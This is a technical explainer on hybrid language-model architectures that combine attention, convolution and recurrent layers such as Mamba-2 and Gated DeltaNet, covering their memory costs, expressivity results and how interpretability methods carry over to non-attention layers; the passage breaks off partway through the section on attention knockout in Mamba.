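# Interpreting hybrid sequence models: what recurrent, convolutional and attention layers assume, and how to make it explicit

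## What are recurrent, convolutional and attention layers, and how do hybrid models combine them?

A hybrid sequence model is a language model that uses more than one kind of layer to carry information from earlier parts of a text to later parts. The Transformer, the design behind most large language models, uses only attention, which gives the model access at every word to a stored record of each earlier word. Many newer models replace most of the attention layers with recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size, or with convolutions, which blend each word with its close neighbours. This saves memory and time on long texts. It also changes where a model stores information about earlier text, which matters for explaining how the model reaches its outputs because researchers built most methods for doing so around attention.

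### The residual stream and the token mixer

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers. The vector then passes up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector at one position as it enters layer $l$, and $f_l$ is what that layer computes. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays available to every later layer unless something in between cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

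Two kinds of component write to the stream. A feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each position separately, and a token mixer moves information between positions. Each block of *Griffin* (2024), an early hybrid of recurrence and attention, adds the output of a "temporal-mixing" component to the stream and then the output of an MLP. Nearly every model below does the same. Attention, convolution and recurrence are three ways to build the mixer. Because all three take one vector per position and return one, a designer can swap one for another and leave the rest of the network nearly unchanged. In Olmo 3, a Transformer with 7 billion parameters, three quarters of the attention layers reach only a limited window of recent tokens. For *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced those layers with recurrent ones and adjusted a few sizes to keep the parameter count level.

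### Attention

An attention layer multiplies the vector at each position $t$ by learned matrices to get a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. Its output at position $t$ is a weighted average of all the values so far:

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} w_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad w_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

The product $q_t^\top k_i$ is a single number that is large when the query and the key point in the same direction. The number of entries in a key is $d$. The exponential and the division, together called the softmax, turn these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The sums stop at $t$ because the model cannot use tokens it has not yet produced. A real layer runs several of these computations in parallel, each called a head and each with its own matrices.

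To generate the next token, the layer needs the keys and values of every token before it, so the model stores them in a KV cache. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) calls this an eidetic memory, meaning that nothing in it fades or merges. But the cache grows with every token, and so does the work of reading it. Over a whole text, the number of query-key comparisons grows with the square of the length.

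### Convolution

A causal convolution computes each output from the current input and those just before it, with weights that depend only on distance:

$$y_t = \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} c_j\, x_{t-j}$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at position $t$, $y_t$ the output, $m$ the length of the filter and $c_0, \dots, c_{m-1}$ its learned weights. With $m = 3$, the output mixes a token with the two before it. In the "depthwise" form that language models use, each entry of the vector has its own filter or shares one with a small group of entries. The weights stay the same whatever the tokens are, whereas attention computes its weights from the content. During text generation, a short convolution stores only the last $m-1$ inputs.

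### Linear recurrence and gating

A recurrent layer stores the past in a matrix $S_t$, the recurrent state, with $d_k$ rows and $d_v$ columns (the lengths of a key and a value). In general form:

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

The layer's output at position $t$ is $o_t = S_t^\top q_t$. The matrix $A_t$ transforms the old state, and the term $k_t v_t^\top$ adds new information to it. This term is a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th entry of the key times the $j$-th entry of the value. Multiplying the state by a query returns a sum of the stored values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. The recurrence is linear because the old state is only multiplied by $A_t$. This lets hardware process many tokens of a training text in parallel, which older recurrent networks did not allow.

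Papers on state-space models, the family that includes the Mamba layers, use different notation for the same recurrence. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, write the update as $h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$ and the output as $y_t = C_t^\top h_t$, where $B_t$ corresponds to the key, $x_t$ to the value and $C_t$ to the query. They also note that if $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the same at every token, the recurrence is a convolution with a long filter. Mamba instead computes them from the current token. Such a quantity, computed from the input and used to scale what a layer keeps, writes or outputs, is called a gate.

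Mamba-2, Dao and Gu's own layer, reduces $A_t$ to one number per head:

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top$$

The gate $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1. Near 1 the layer keeps its state, and near 0 it wipes it. But one number fades everything in the state equally, so the layer cannot drop a single outdated item and keep the rest. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, proposed the gated delta rule to fix this, and the layer they built on it, Gated DeltaNet, is now one of the two most common recurrent layers in large hybrids, alongside Mamba-2. Its update, written with keys as rows, is:

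$$S_t = a_t (I - b_t k_t k_t^\top) S_{t-1} + b_t k_t v_t^\top$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing when it multiplies another matrix. The key $k_t$ has length 1, and $b_t$, a second gate between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the write. The product $k_t k_t^\top$ picks out whatever the state holds under the current key. So the layer shrinks the whole state by $a_t$, erases a fraction $b_t$ of what it held under this key, and writes the same fraction of the new value there. Rearranging the terms makes the logic plainer:

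$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + b_t k_t \left( v_t - a_t S_{t-1}^\top k_t \right)^\top$$

The bracket is the difference between the new value and the value the faded state returns for the current key. If the two match, the layer writes nothing to the state. Yang and colleagues interpret the ungated rule as one step of gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S^\top k_t - v_t \rVert^2$. In this interpretation, $b_t$ is the learning rate, and $a_t$ adds a gradual decay of old weights.

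For example, if keys have two entries and values are single numbers, the state might hold 3 under the key (1, 0) and 2 under the key (0, 1). A token then arrives with key (1, 0) and value 5. Mamba-2 with $a_t = 0.9$ stores 0.9 × 3 + 5 = 7.7 under the first key and 1.8 under the second. The gated delta rule with the same $a_t$ and $b_t = 1$ stores 5 and 1.8. With $a_t = 1$ it stores 5 and 2, replacing the first value and leaving the second unchanged. In a trained model, keys are rarely at right angles to each other, so writing under one key usually changes the values stored under others slightly.

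A recurrent layer contains more than the recurrence. In Yang and colleagues' design, the queries, keys and values pass through a short convolution before they reach the state, and the output passes through a normalisation and another gate before returning to the stream. Mamba-2 layers also have a short convolution, usually four tokens wide. Removing such a layer from a model therefore removes a convolution too. In a variant, Merrill and colleagues double $b_t$ in the erasing term, so that a write can flip the sign of what the state held under a key as well as shrink it.

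### Why mix them

The first argument for hybrid models is that they save memory, and the saving per layer can be calculated from Merrill and colleagues' figures. At a length of 32,768 tokens, an attention layer with 32 heads of 128 numbers each must store 32,768 × 32 × 128 numbers for the keys and as many again for the values. This is 268 million numbers, or 512 MiB at two bytes each. A recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid has 30 heads, each with a state of 96 by 192, so it stores 0.55 million numbers, or 1.05 MiB, regardless of sequence length. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of recurrence, because many current Transformers no longer store keys and values for every head. If groups of four query heads share one set (grouped-query attention), the attention layer needs 128 MiB instead of 512 MiB. If it also reaches back only 4,096 tokens (sliding-window attention), it needs 16 MiB.

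Savings in computation depend more on length, and are small or absent for short texts. Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, calculate that with 8,000 tokens of context a Transformer of 1 billion parameters needs only about 18% more computation per sample than a Mamba model, although the Transformer's cache takes up 256 MiB and Mamba's 13.4 MiB. Ku, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*, argue that layers with a fixed-size state are generally slower than attention under ordinary training conditions, where texts are short and models wide. Dao and Gu found that Mamba-2 overtook a well-optimised attention program in speed at about 2,000 tokens and was six times as fast at 16,000.

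Texts have been getting longer, though. Reasoning models write out their intermediate work at length before they answer, and in *Nemotron-H*, NVIDIA (2025) gives this as its reason for moving to hybrids. With inputs of 65,536 tokens, its hybrids ran up to three times as fast as Transformers of similar size. Designers still keep some attention layers because a fixed-size state must lose detail as the text grows, while attention can retrieve an exact token from far back.

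### Sequential and parallel hybrids

A sequential hybrid uses one kind of mixer in each layer and alternates the kinds up the stack. According to its model card, Qwen3.5-4B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, repeats one pattern eight times: three Gated DeltaNet layers, then one attention layer, each with its own feed-forward network. This gives 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers. Only the attention layers need a cache, and each stores 4 key heads and 4 value heads of 256 numbers per token. At the model's native length of 262,144 tokens and two bytes per number, the cache takes 8 GiB, compared with 32 GiB if all 32 layers used attention. The 24 recurrent states together take about 24 MiB, so almost everything the model stores about a long text is in the attention layers.

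In Nemotron-H-8B, one in seven token mixers is attention, compared with one in four in Qwen3.5-4B. NVIDIA lists 52 layers for Nemotron-H-8B, 4 of them attention, but it counts feed-forward networks as separate layers. Qwen counts a mixer and its feed-forward network as one layer, so the two layer counts can't be compared directly. The other 48 layers in Nemotron-H-8B are 24 feed-forward networks and 24 Mamba-2 layers, which gives the model 28 token mixers. The smaller Nemotron-H-4B also has 24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers, according to *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

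Developers chose the proportions by trial and error. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) describes training small 24-layer hybrids with varying shares of attention and comparing their prediction error. In its larger models, about 8% of all layers, including feed-forward layers, were attention. NVIDIA adopted that figure. Wang and colleagues later analysed 72 trained models and put the useful range at three to six recurrent layers per attention layer, as cited in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026). Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-H are at the two ends of that range.

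A parallel hybrid runs both mixers on the same input inside one block and combines the results. In the case of Falcon-H1, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, Borobia and colleagues write the block as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_{\text{attn}}(h_l) + f_{\text{ssm}}(h_l)$$

where $f_{\text{attn}}$ is the attention path and $f_{\text{ssm}}$ the Mamba-2 path (the block's feed-forward network is left out of the formula). Every block has both: 36 blocks in the version with half a billion parameters and 32 in the one with 3 billion, as *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) records. Neither path can use what the other computes until the next block. In a sequential hybrid, by contrast, an attention layer always works on a stream to which the recurrent layers below it have already added.

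A model can combine the two designs. Bae and colleagues built models that alternate parallel blocks with plain Mamba blocks, and at sizes of up to 3 billion parameters these gave the best balance of quality and speed they found. However, most released hybrids are sequential because, according to Bae and colleagues, that design works well in practice and is easy to implement.

### Convolution with attention

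Some hybrids have no Mamba- or DeltaNet-style recurrent layers. LFM2, Liquid AI's family of small models for phones and laptops, combines attention with gated short convolutions. Each convolution layer computes three vectors, $B$, $C$ and $\tilde{h}$, from each token's vector. It multiplies $B$ and $\tilde{h}$ entry by entry, passes the product through a convolution three tokens wide, multiplies the result by $C$ entry by entry, and applies a final learned matrix. The convolution filter is the same for every token, but the gates $B$ and $C$ depend on the token's content, so they control how much of the token enters the convolution and how much of the resulting mixture is passed on. LFM2-1.2B has 10 convolution layers and 6 attention layers, and the 2.6-billion-parameter version has 22 convolution layers and 8 attention layers.

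Liquid AI (2025), in *LFM2 Technical Report*, arrived at this design through an automated search that trained candidate models and timed them on real devices. The candidates included Mamba, Mamba-2 and several forms of linear attention. Once a few attention layers were in place, adding any of these to the short convolutions did not improve average quality within the same limits on speed and memory. The company concludes that most of the benefit people credit to recurrent layers in hybrids may come from the short convolutions inside them. This strong claim rests on internal tests of small models at contexts of up to 32,000 tokens, where a long-lived state helps least. Still, it is a good reason to examine the convolution and the state separately when studying a recurrent layer.

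StripedHyena 2, the subject of Ku and colleagues' paper, uses convolutions that span 7 positions, 128 positions or the whole sequence. The longest filters are sums of decaying exponentials, so the model can also run them as a recurrence with a fixed-size state. The 7-billion-parameter version has a depth of 32 and interleaves 5 attention operators with its convolutional blocks. The architecture's main use is in Evo 2, a model of DNA, and the evidence for it comes from that work. After training on 400 billion letters of DNA, the mix of all three convolution lengths reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 2.83, against 3.09 for attention throughout. The same ranking may not hold for ordinary text, since a single letter of DNA carries far less information than a word.

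| Model | Design | Recurrent or convolutional mixers | Attention mixers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | sequential | 18 Gated DeltaNet | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | sequential | 24 Gated DeltaNet | 8 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | sequential | 24 Mamba-2 | 4 |
| Nemotron-H-56B | sequential | 54 Mamba-2 | 10 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | parallel | 36 Mamba-2 | 36 |
| LFM2-1.2B | sequential | 10 short convolution | 6 |
| LFM2-2.6B | sequential | 22 short convolution | 8 |

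### Hybrids in use in December 2026

Hybrids are now a normal choice for models with published weights. NVIDIA has used them for three generations. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a model with 28 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family made mostly of Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with a handful of attention layers. Mixture-of-experts layers are feed-forward layers that use only a few of their many sub-networks for any one token. The family's 120-billion-parameter model has 88 layers (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026). Bae and colleagues also list IBM's Granite 4.0, Jamba, Hunyuan-TurboS, MiniMax-01 and Kimi Linear among the sequential hybrids.

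Alibaba's models have moved furthest from the textbook scheme. In August 2026 the Qwen team released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a preview of the architecture planned for Qwen4. It pairs Gated DeltaNet with a new sparse form of attention (PyTorchKR, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). It also widens the residual stream into four lanes, which the layers read and write through gates, and adds embeddings that the model looks up from several neighbouring tokens at once, so some mixing between tokens happens before the first token mixer. Alibaba has since launched Qwen4-Max (Deutscher, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*) and published the weights of a smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B (TechNode, 2026, *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*). Both are hybrids if Qwen4 kept the previewed architecture. Outsiders cannot check whether a model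 is a hybrid when its maker publishes neither its weights nor its design.

### The basic tools of interpretation

Mechanistic interpretation means trying to explain what a trained network does by identifying which components store information, which move it, and which turn it into an output. Researchers developed its standard tools mostly on Transformers.

Ablation means switching a component off and measuring the effect on the model's performance. In a sequential hybrid, Borobia and colleagues replace $h_l + f_l(h_l)$ with $h_l$, so the residual stream passes through the layer unchanged. In Falcon-H1, they set one path's output to zero and leave the other running. They warn that the two operations are not equivalent, because skipping a whole layer in Qwen3.5 also removes its feed-forward network.

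Activation patching replaces a value inside a model with the value the same model computed on a different input. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with Paris, and the same sentence about Italy with Rome. If copying one layer's output from the Italian run into the French run changes the answer to Rome, that output identifies the country and the model uses it.

A linear probe is a simple classifier, essentially a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, from a model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it.

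A sparse autoencoder is a smaller, separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing, such as a topic or a grammatical role, whereas a single entry of the original vector often responds to several. They check this by collecting the passages on which a direction is active and by adding or removing the direction to see how the model's output changes.

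Interpretation research often uses a mechanism called induction as a test case. If the name "Marta Quill" occurs in a text and "Marta" comes up again later, a model can predict "Quill" in two steps. First, an early layer records at the position of "Quill" that the previous token was "Marta". Then, at the second "Marta", a later layer uses that record to find the position of "Quill" and copies the token as its prediction. In a Transformer, attention heads carry out both steps. The first step only needs information from one token back, so in a hybrid model a short convolution could also do it.

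## What does each kind of layer assume about a sequence?

A structural assumption is a built-in restriction on how a layer can store, weight or reach earlier tokens. It is also called an inductive bias, because it makes some solutions easier to find in training than others. Attention, convolution and recurrence each have their own assumptions, which apply before training begins.

### Separate records, fixed filters and one shared state

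Attention assumes that any earlier token may matter. The layer stores each token's key and value separately and computes their relevance only when a query arrives, so a token that had no influence for ten thousand positions can still receive nearly all the weight at the next one. Because of the softmax, the output is always a weighted average of the stored values. Repeating every token twice leaves this average unchanged, which makes counting difficult. Shuffling the stored pairs also leaves it unchanged, so Transformers add position information to the queries and keys. Hybrids may need less of this information. Merrill and colleagues removed it from Olmo Hybrid late in training, on the hypothesis that the recurrent layers already convey order. The model then scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a benchmark of long-text tasks, against 76.9 for a version that kept it.

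A convolution assumes that the tokens just before the current one matter and that the same rule for combining them works everywhere in the text. It selects tokens only by their distance from the current one, so it cannot search for the most recent name in the text. Stacking layers extends the reach slowly. The ten convolution layers of LFM2-1.2B, each three tokens wide, together reach 20 tokens back. LFM2's gates relax the assumption that one rule works everywhere, and the sequence-long filters in StripedHyena 2 do not assume that the relevant tokens are nearby.

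A recurrent layer assumes that whatever matters about the past fits in a state of fixed size. It has to select what to keep as each token arrives, before any later query exists. Most recurrent layers also give more weight to recent tokens. With a gate of 0.99 at every step, 37% of what a token adds to the state remains after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. But the gate depends on the input, so a trained layer can hold it near 1 for long stretches.

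A fixed-size state is more restrictive for some texts than for others, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues give an exact measure. An attention head computes a table of weights for each text. Cutting the text at some position picks out one block of this table, the weights that later tokens give to earlier ones. The rank of the block is the number of linearly independent rows in it. The largest rank over all cuts is the smallest state dimension with which a linear recurrence can reproduce the head's output exactly. If all later tokens weight the earlier ones in the same proportions, the rank is 1. If the second half of a 1,000-token text copies the first half token by token, and each token attends only to the one it copies, the rank at the midpoint is 500. The theorem allows a recurrence tailored to each text, so a real layer, which has one set of weights for all texts, may need a larger state.

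| Layer | What it stores | How it finds it | What it loses | What the input controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | a key and a value for every earlier token | match between query and key | nothing | all the weights |
| Sliding-window attention | the same, for recent tokens only | match between query and key | everything outside the window | the weights inside the window |
| Gated short convolution | the last few inputs | distance | everything outside the filter | the gates, but not the filter |
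| Mamba-2 | one matrix per head | match between query and merged keys | all old writes, at one shared rate | decay, keys, values, queries |
| Gated DeltaNet | one matrix per head | match between query and merged keys | the same, plus what the current key overwrites | the same, plus write strength |

### Two writes in one state

A small example shows how merged and separate storage differ. A layer stores the value 10 under the key (1, 0), then the value 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and they overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. Each key has two components and each value is a single number, so the state is a pair of numbers. Nothing decays, and the delta rule uses its full step size of 1.

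Additive writing, the Mamba-2 scheme without decay, gives the state 10 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (13, 4). Reading it with the two keys returns 13 and 11. Under the delta rule, the state after the first write is (10, 0), and reading it with the second key returns 6. The value to store is 5, so the error is −1, and the layer corrects it by adding −1 × (0.6, 0.8), which gives (9.4, −0.8). Reading with the second key now returns exactly 5, but reading with the first returns 9.4 instead of 10.

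| Memory | State after both writes | Read with (1, 0) | Read with (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (13, 4) | 13 | 11 |
| Delta rule | (9.4, −0.8) | 9.4 | 5 |
| Delta rule, writes in reverse order | (10, 4) | 10 | 9.2 |
| Attention | two separate pairs | about 10, if the query is sharp | about 5, if the query is sharp |

Attention stores both pairs unchanged, but its output can still blend them. By the softmax formula, a query of (1, 0) returns about 7.9 because the second key also matches fairly well, while a query of (20, 0) returns 9.98. The blending happens when attention reads the pairs, so a later query can still separate them.

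Different writes can produce the same recurrent state, so the state alone does not identify what was stored. For example, storing 13 under (1, 0) and 4 under (0, 1) also gives (13, 4). The state can also hold information in directions that the layer never reads, which makes it harder to interpret. Multiplying (13, 4) by (1, −0.75) returns exactly 10, the original first value, because this direction is at right angles to the second key. A linear probe could learn this direction and recover 10, while the model's own query still returns 13. Keys with two entries allow at most two values to be separated this way. The keys in Olmo Hybrid have 96 entries, so when a head stores more than 96 pairs, no readout can separate all the values.

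Under the delta rule, what a token writes depends on what the state already holds. In the example, the second token adds −1 times its key, but without the first token it would have added 5 times its key. Deleting one token's write and recomputing the rest therefore changes later writes too. Under additive writing, by contrast, each token within a single layer contributes the same amount regardless of the others.

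### What each layer can represent

The delta rule's sensitivity to order is a nuisance in that example, but it helps in tasks where order matters. The standard test is state tracking, where the layer must apply a series of updates and report the result, as in following a ball under cups that someone keeps swapping. Theorists ask whether a layer can represent such a task, meaning that a single setting of its weights solves it for sequences of every length.

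A recurrent layer can exchange two entries of its state in one step if its transition matrix can have a negative eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it otherwise leaves alone, and a negative one flips that direction. Take the key $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. With the doubled erasing term of Olmo Hybrid's variant, the strongest possible update is

$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{and without doubling} \qquad I - kk^\top = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

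The left-hand matrix turns a state of (10, 5) into (5, 10). The right-hand one turns the same state into (7.5, 7.5), losing the information about which entry was larger.

*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves that this matters even for parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A single number $h$ is enough to solve it if the layer replaces $h$ with $1 - h$ at every 1 and leaves it unchanged at every 0. The replacement multiplies $h$ by −1 and adds 1, so it needs a negative eigenvalue. If all eigenvalues are real and at least zero, a long run of ones drives the state towards a limit or to infinity, and at finite precision the layer eventually cannot distinguish odd counts from even ones. The theorem covers any fixed number of layers. Counting modulo 3 also requires a matrix that is not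 triangular, which excludes Mamba's diagonal matrices even with negative entries. A linear recurrence can recognise any pattern that a finite-state machine can if it uses products of several delta-style matrices, each with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. A single DeltaNet layer applies only one such matrix per token. According to *DeltaProduct* (2025), that is enough for parity and for swaps of two elements, while other tracking tasks need several layers.

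Transformers with a fixed number of layers, and numbers whose precision grows only with the logarithm of the text length, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a depth that stays the same however long the input gets. Tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class where circuit depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, but this is unproved. If they are right, these Transformers cannot track such rearrangements in sequences of every length. The limit on recurrent layers does not depend on an unproved assumption, because a state that holds few bits cannot return an arbitrary entry from a long list.

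Merrill and colleagues combined the two obstacles in one task, which they call state-based recall. The input is a list of bits, five pointers to positions in the list, and a series of swaps among the pointers. The model must return the bit that the first pointer refers to after the swaps. A hybrid can follow the swaps in Gated DeltaNet layers and then look up the bit with attention, or it can look up all five bits first and then swap them. The proof assumes negative eigenvalues, logarithmic precision and an idealised attention that averages only over the best-matching positions. If attention comes first, the pointers must also be written in unary (as a count of marks). No pure recurrent model can represent the task under these conditions, and no pure Transformer can if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. They also prove that hybrids can solve every problem in NC¹, including evaluating Boolean formulas, if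 the input ends with enough blank tokens for working space. Transformers with the same padding stay in TC⁰.

*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) reaches a similar separation without the unproved conjecture. It assumes instead that models store numbers at constant precision, however long the text. The task is to combine one requested bit of a string with the parity of the whole string. One Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers solve it without intermediate tokens, with a width that grows logarithmically. Attention-only models of fixed depth and similar width need intermediate tokens, and the number needed grows at least as a power of the input length. A pure Gated DeltaNet model needs a state of at least $n-1$ bits for a string of $n$ bits, however many intermediate tokens it writes, because the request comes after the string. Steifer's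 hybrid has only positive eigenvalues, like Qwen's models. It avoids the parity limit by representing each bit as two tokens, to which the DeltaNet layer applies two different updates.

Recurrent layers cannot replace attention layers in every task, however. Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, studied a chain of $L$ lookups where each result determines the next. Small models with $L+1$ full-attention layers can solve it in one pass. Hybrids with $L-1$ full-attention layers cannot, even with $2^{3L^2}$ recurrent linear-attention layers after each. But this impossibility result applies only if the number of heads, times the size of a head, times the bits per number, is at most $n^{2^{-4L-2}}$, where $n$ is the text length. For $L = 2$ the exponent is 1/1,024, so a layer with 32 heads of 128 numbers at 16 bits would meet the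 condition only for texts of at least $2^{16384}$ tokens. The result therefore describes how the architectures behave in the limit, and doesn't rule out hybrids solving the task at the lengths models actually process.

### What training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist does not mean that training will find them. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* by turning the shuffling task into next-token prediction. Their training texts were Python sessions in which commands rearranged five variables and occasional print statements revealed part of the result. They compared a Transformer and two DeltaNets, one with negative eigenvalues and one without, each with 280 million parameters. Only the DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task reliably. It succeeded with all five random seeds and kept working on sessions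 longer than those in training.

They then used the theory to find the mechanism. A head must set its step size to 2 to flip a direction, and one head in layer 12 did this almost constantly. Its keys also occupied far fewer dimensions than those of any other head. Accuracy collapsed when they gradually restricted that head to non-negative eigenvalues, but the same restriction on any other head changed nothing. An expressivity theorem is most useful for interpretation when it predicts an observable pattern like this, because an intervention can then test whether the model depends on it. Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear use Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues. No head in those models can flip a direction of its state in one step, so any explanation of how they follow swaps needs a different mechanism.

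Ordinary code is harder than these sessions because a reader often cannot see which update happened. If a program swaps two variables with probability one half, the model should store a probability for each possible state. When a print statement rules some states out, the model has to set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest to add up to one. Rescaling requires division, which a linear recurrence cannot perform. Siems and colleagues constructed sequences on which the stored probabilities therefore shrink exponentially.

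Merrill and colleagues trained small four-layer models on their own tasks, and the results broadly follow the theory. The hybrid stayed near perfect on tracking, recall and the combination of the two. The purely recurrent model fell to 68% when recalling one of 128 bits. Without negative eigenvalues, the hybrid dropped to 57% on the combined task with 128 swaps, where guessing gives 50%. These scores come from the best of many training runs. Training for tracking and the combined task, but not recall, also used a curriculum of increasing difficulty and texts with intermediate answers. At a learning rate of 0.001, every architecture failed to learn the combined task, including the hybrid that can represent it.

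On natural text the differences are much smaller. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, a Transformer, on identical tokens. On average, the hybrid gave the correct token about 3.9% more probability when it was a content word, such as a noun or verb, and 2.4% more when it was a function word. This advantage almost vanished where the text repeated an earlier phrase. In constructed tests, the hybrid was better at recalling which of two people had a given attribute, and the Transformer was better at predicting closing brackets.

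Li and Merrill suggest that recurrent layers help to track the people and things a text has introduced, though they call this explanation speculative. They are right to be cautious, because none of the theorems above shows that either model is incapable of either constructed test. Both models have attention, which can look up an attribute or find an opening bracket. The differences between them therefore reflect what each model learned in training, which cannot be determined from a list of the tasks its architecture can represent.

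### Expressivity or inductive bias

Merrill and colleagues nevertheless argue that designers should put expressivity first. An architecture should be able to represent as many natural problems as possible, as long as it remains trainable and fast on parallel hardware, and training should choose among the solutions. On the classical view, a more flexible model needs more data because it can learn more wrong solutions, so a restriction that suits the data is an advantage. Merrill and colleagues reply that deep networks already tend towards simple solutions, so extra flexibility does little harm.

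They also suggest why being able to track swaps might improve a model's predictions on ordinary text. They assume that language modelling consists of many separate skills, most of them rare. A model needs few examples to learn a skill that its architecture can represent. Otherwise it has to approximate the skill with something like a large lookup table, which takes more examples and perhaps more parameters. A more expressive architecture therefore learns more skills from the same text. In their model of the process, this lowers the whole curve of error against data without changing how steeply it falls. Their experiments with models of up to about 1 billion parameters fit this pattern. The coefficient that measures the need for data was 83.7 for hybrids and 94.9 for Transformers, and the slopes were statistically indistinguishable. Extrapolating, they estimate that a Transformer needs 1.3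 times as much text as a hybrid to reach the same error at 1 billion parameters, and 1.9 times as much at 70 billion.

The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from the same paper. Removing negative eigenvalues ruined the small hybrid on the combined task but made almost no difference to language modelling. At 1 billion parameters, the hybrid's error was 0.669 bits per byte with them and 0.667 without. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this may conflict with their theory. They leave open whether Gated DeltaNet can represent more than a Transformer even without negative eigenvalues, and whether some other benefit explains its results. A comparison with Mamba-2, which is confined to TC⁰, fits their account better, because its hybrid had an error of 0.698, worse than the plain Transformer's 0.682. But Mamba-2 also cannot overwrite a single key, so this comparison does not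 isolate state tracking either.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues report evidence for both sides. They converted one 8-billion-parameter Transformer into several hybrids, each replacing half of the attention layers with a different kind of layer. On long-text tasks, Gated DeltaNet averaged 48.4 and Mamba-2 47.0, which matches their order of expressiveness. Gated KalmaNet, a more expressive layer whose erasing step takes all earlier keys into account, averaged 48.6, but that gain is too small to be strong evidence. All three beat sliding-window attention by at least 5.5% in relative terms, although the 512-token window had two to four times as much memory as the recurrent state. Full attention worked better alongside a lossy summary of the whole text than alongside an exact record of recent tokens. What a layer kept mattered more here than how much it could hold, as the inductive-bias view would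 predict.

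## Which interpretation methods depend on attention, and what happens when they are moved to other layers?

Most methods for explaining a model also rely on assumptions about how it stores the past that come from attention. Some need only the residual stream, which every hybrid has, and these have worked on recurrent and convolutional models with little change. Methods that follow information from one token to another have needed larger changes, and the fixes are still incomplete. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretation, many techniques do not directly apply to Mamba or to RWKV, another family of recurrent language models.

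### Attention maps and attention knockout

An attention map is a picture of the weights that a head gives to each earlier token. Attention knockout turns the picture into an experiment. A researcher sets the weight between two chosen tokens to zero and measures how much less probable the correct answer becomes. Both methods need an explicit weight for every pair of tokens, and a recurrent layer never computes one. It is possible to derive such weights by algebra, which gives an implicit attention matrix. For Mamba, the entry linking a later token $q$ to an earlier token $k$ is

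$$M_{q,k} = C_q^\top \left( \prod_{i=k+1}^{q} A_i \right) B_k$$

This multiplies how token $k$ writes to the state by all the decay since then and by how token $q$ reads the state.

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried to cut single links between tokens by subtracting the corresponding contribution from the layer's output. Often, Mamba-2.8b could still refer to the supposedly hidden token when copying text or recalling facts. They attribute this to the short convolution, which runs before the recurrence and spans four tokens. Because of it, a token's vector enters the recurrence at its own position and at the next three, so removing one entry of the matrix removes only one of the token's four contributions. Subtracting the other three is hard because a nonlinear function follows the convolution and blends the token with its neighbours.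 They instead replaced the token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, a less precise method because it hides the token from all later tokens at once.

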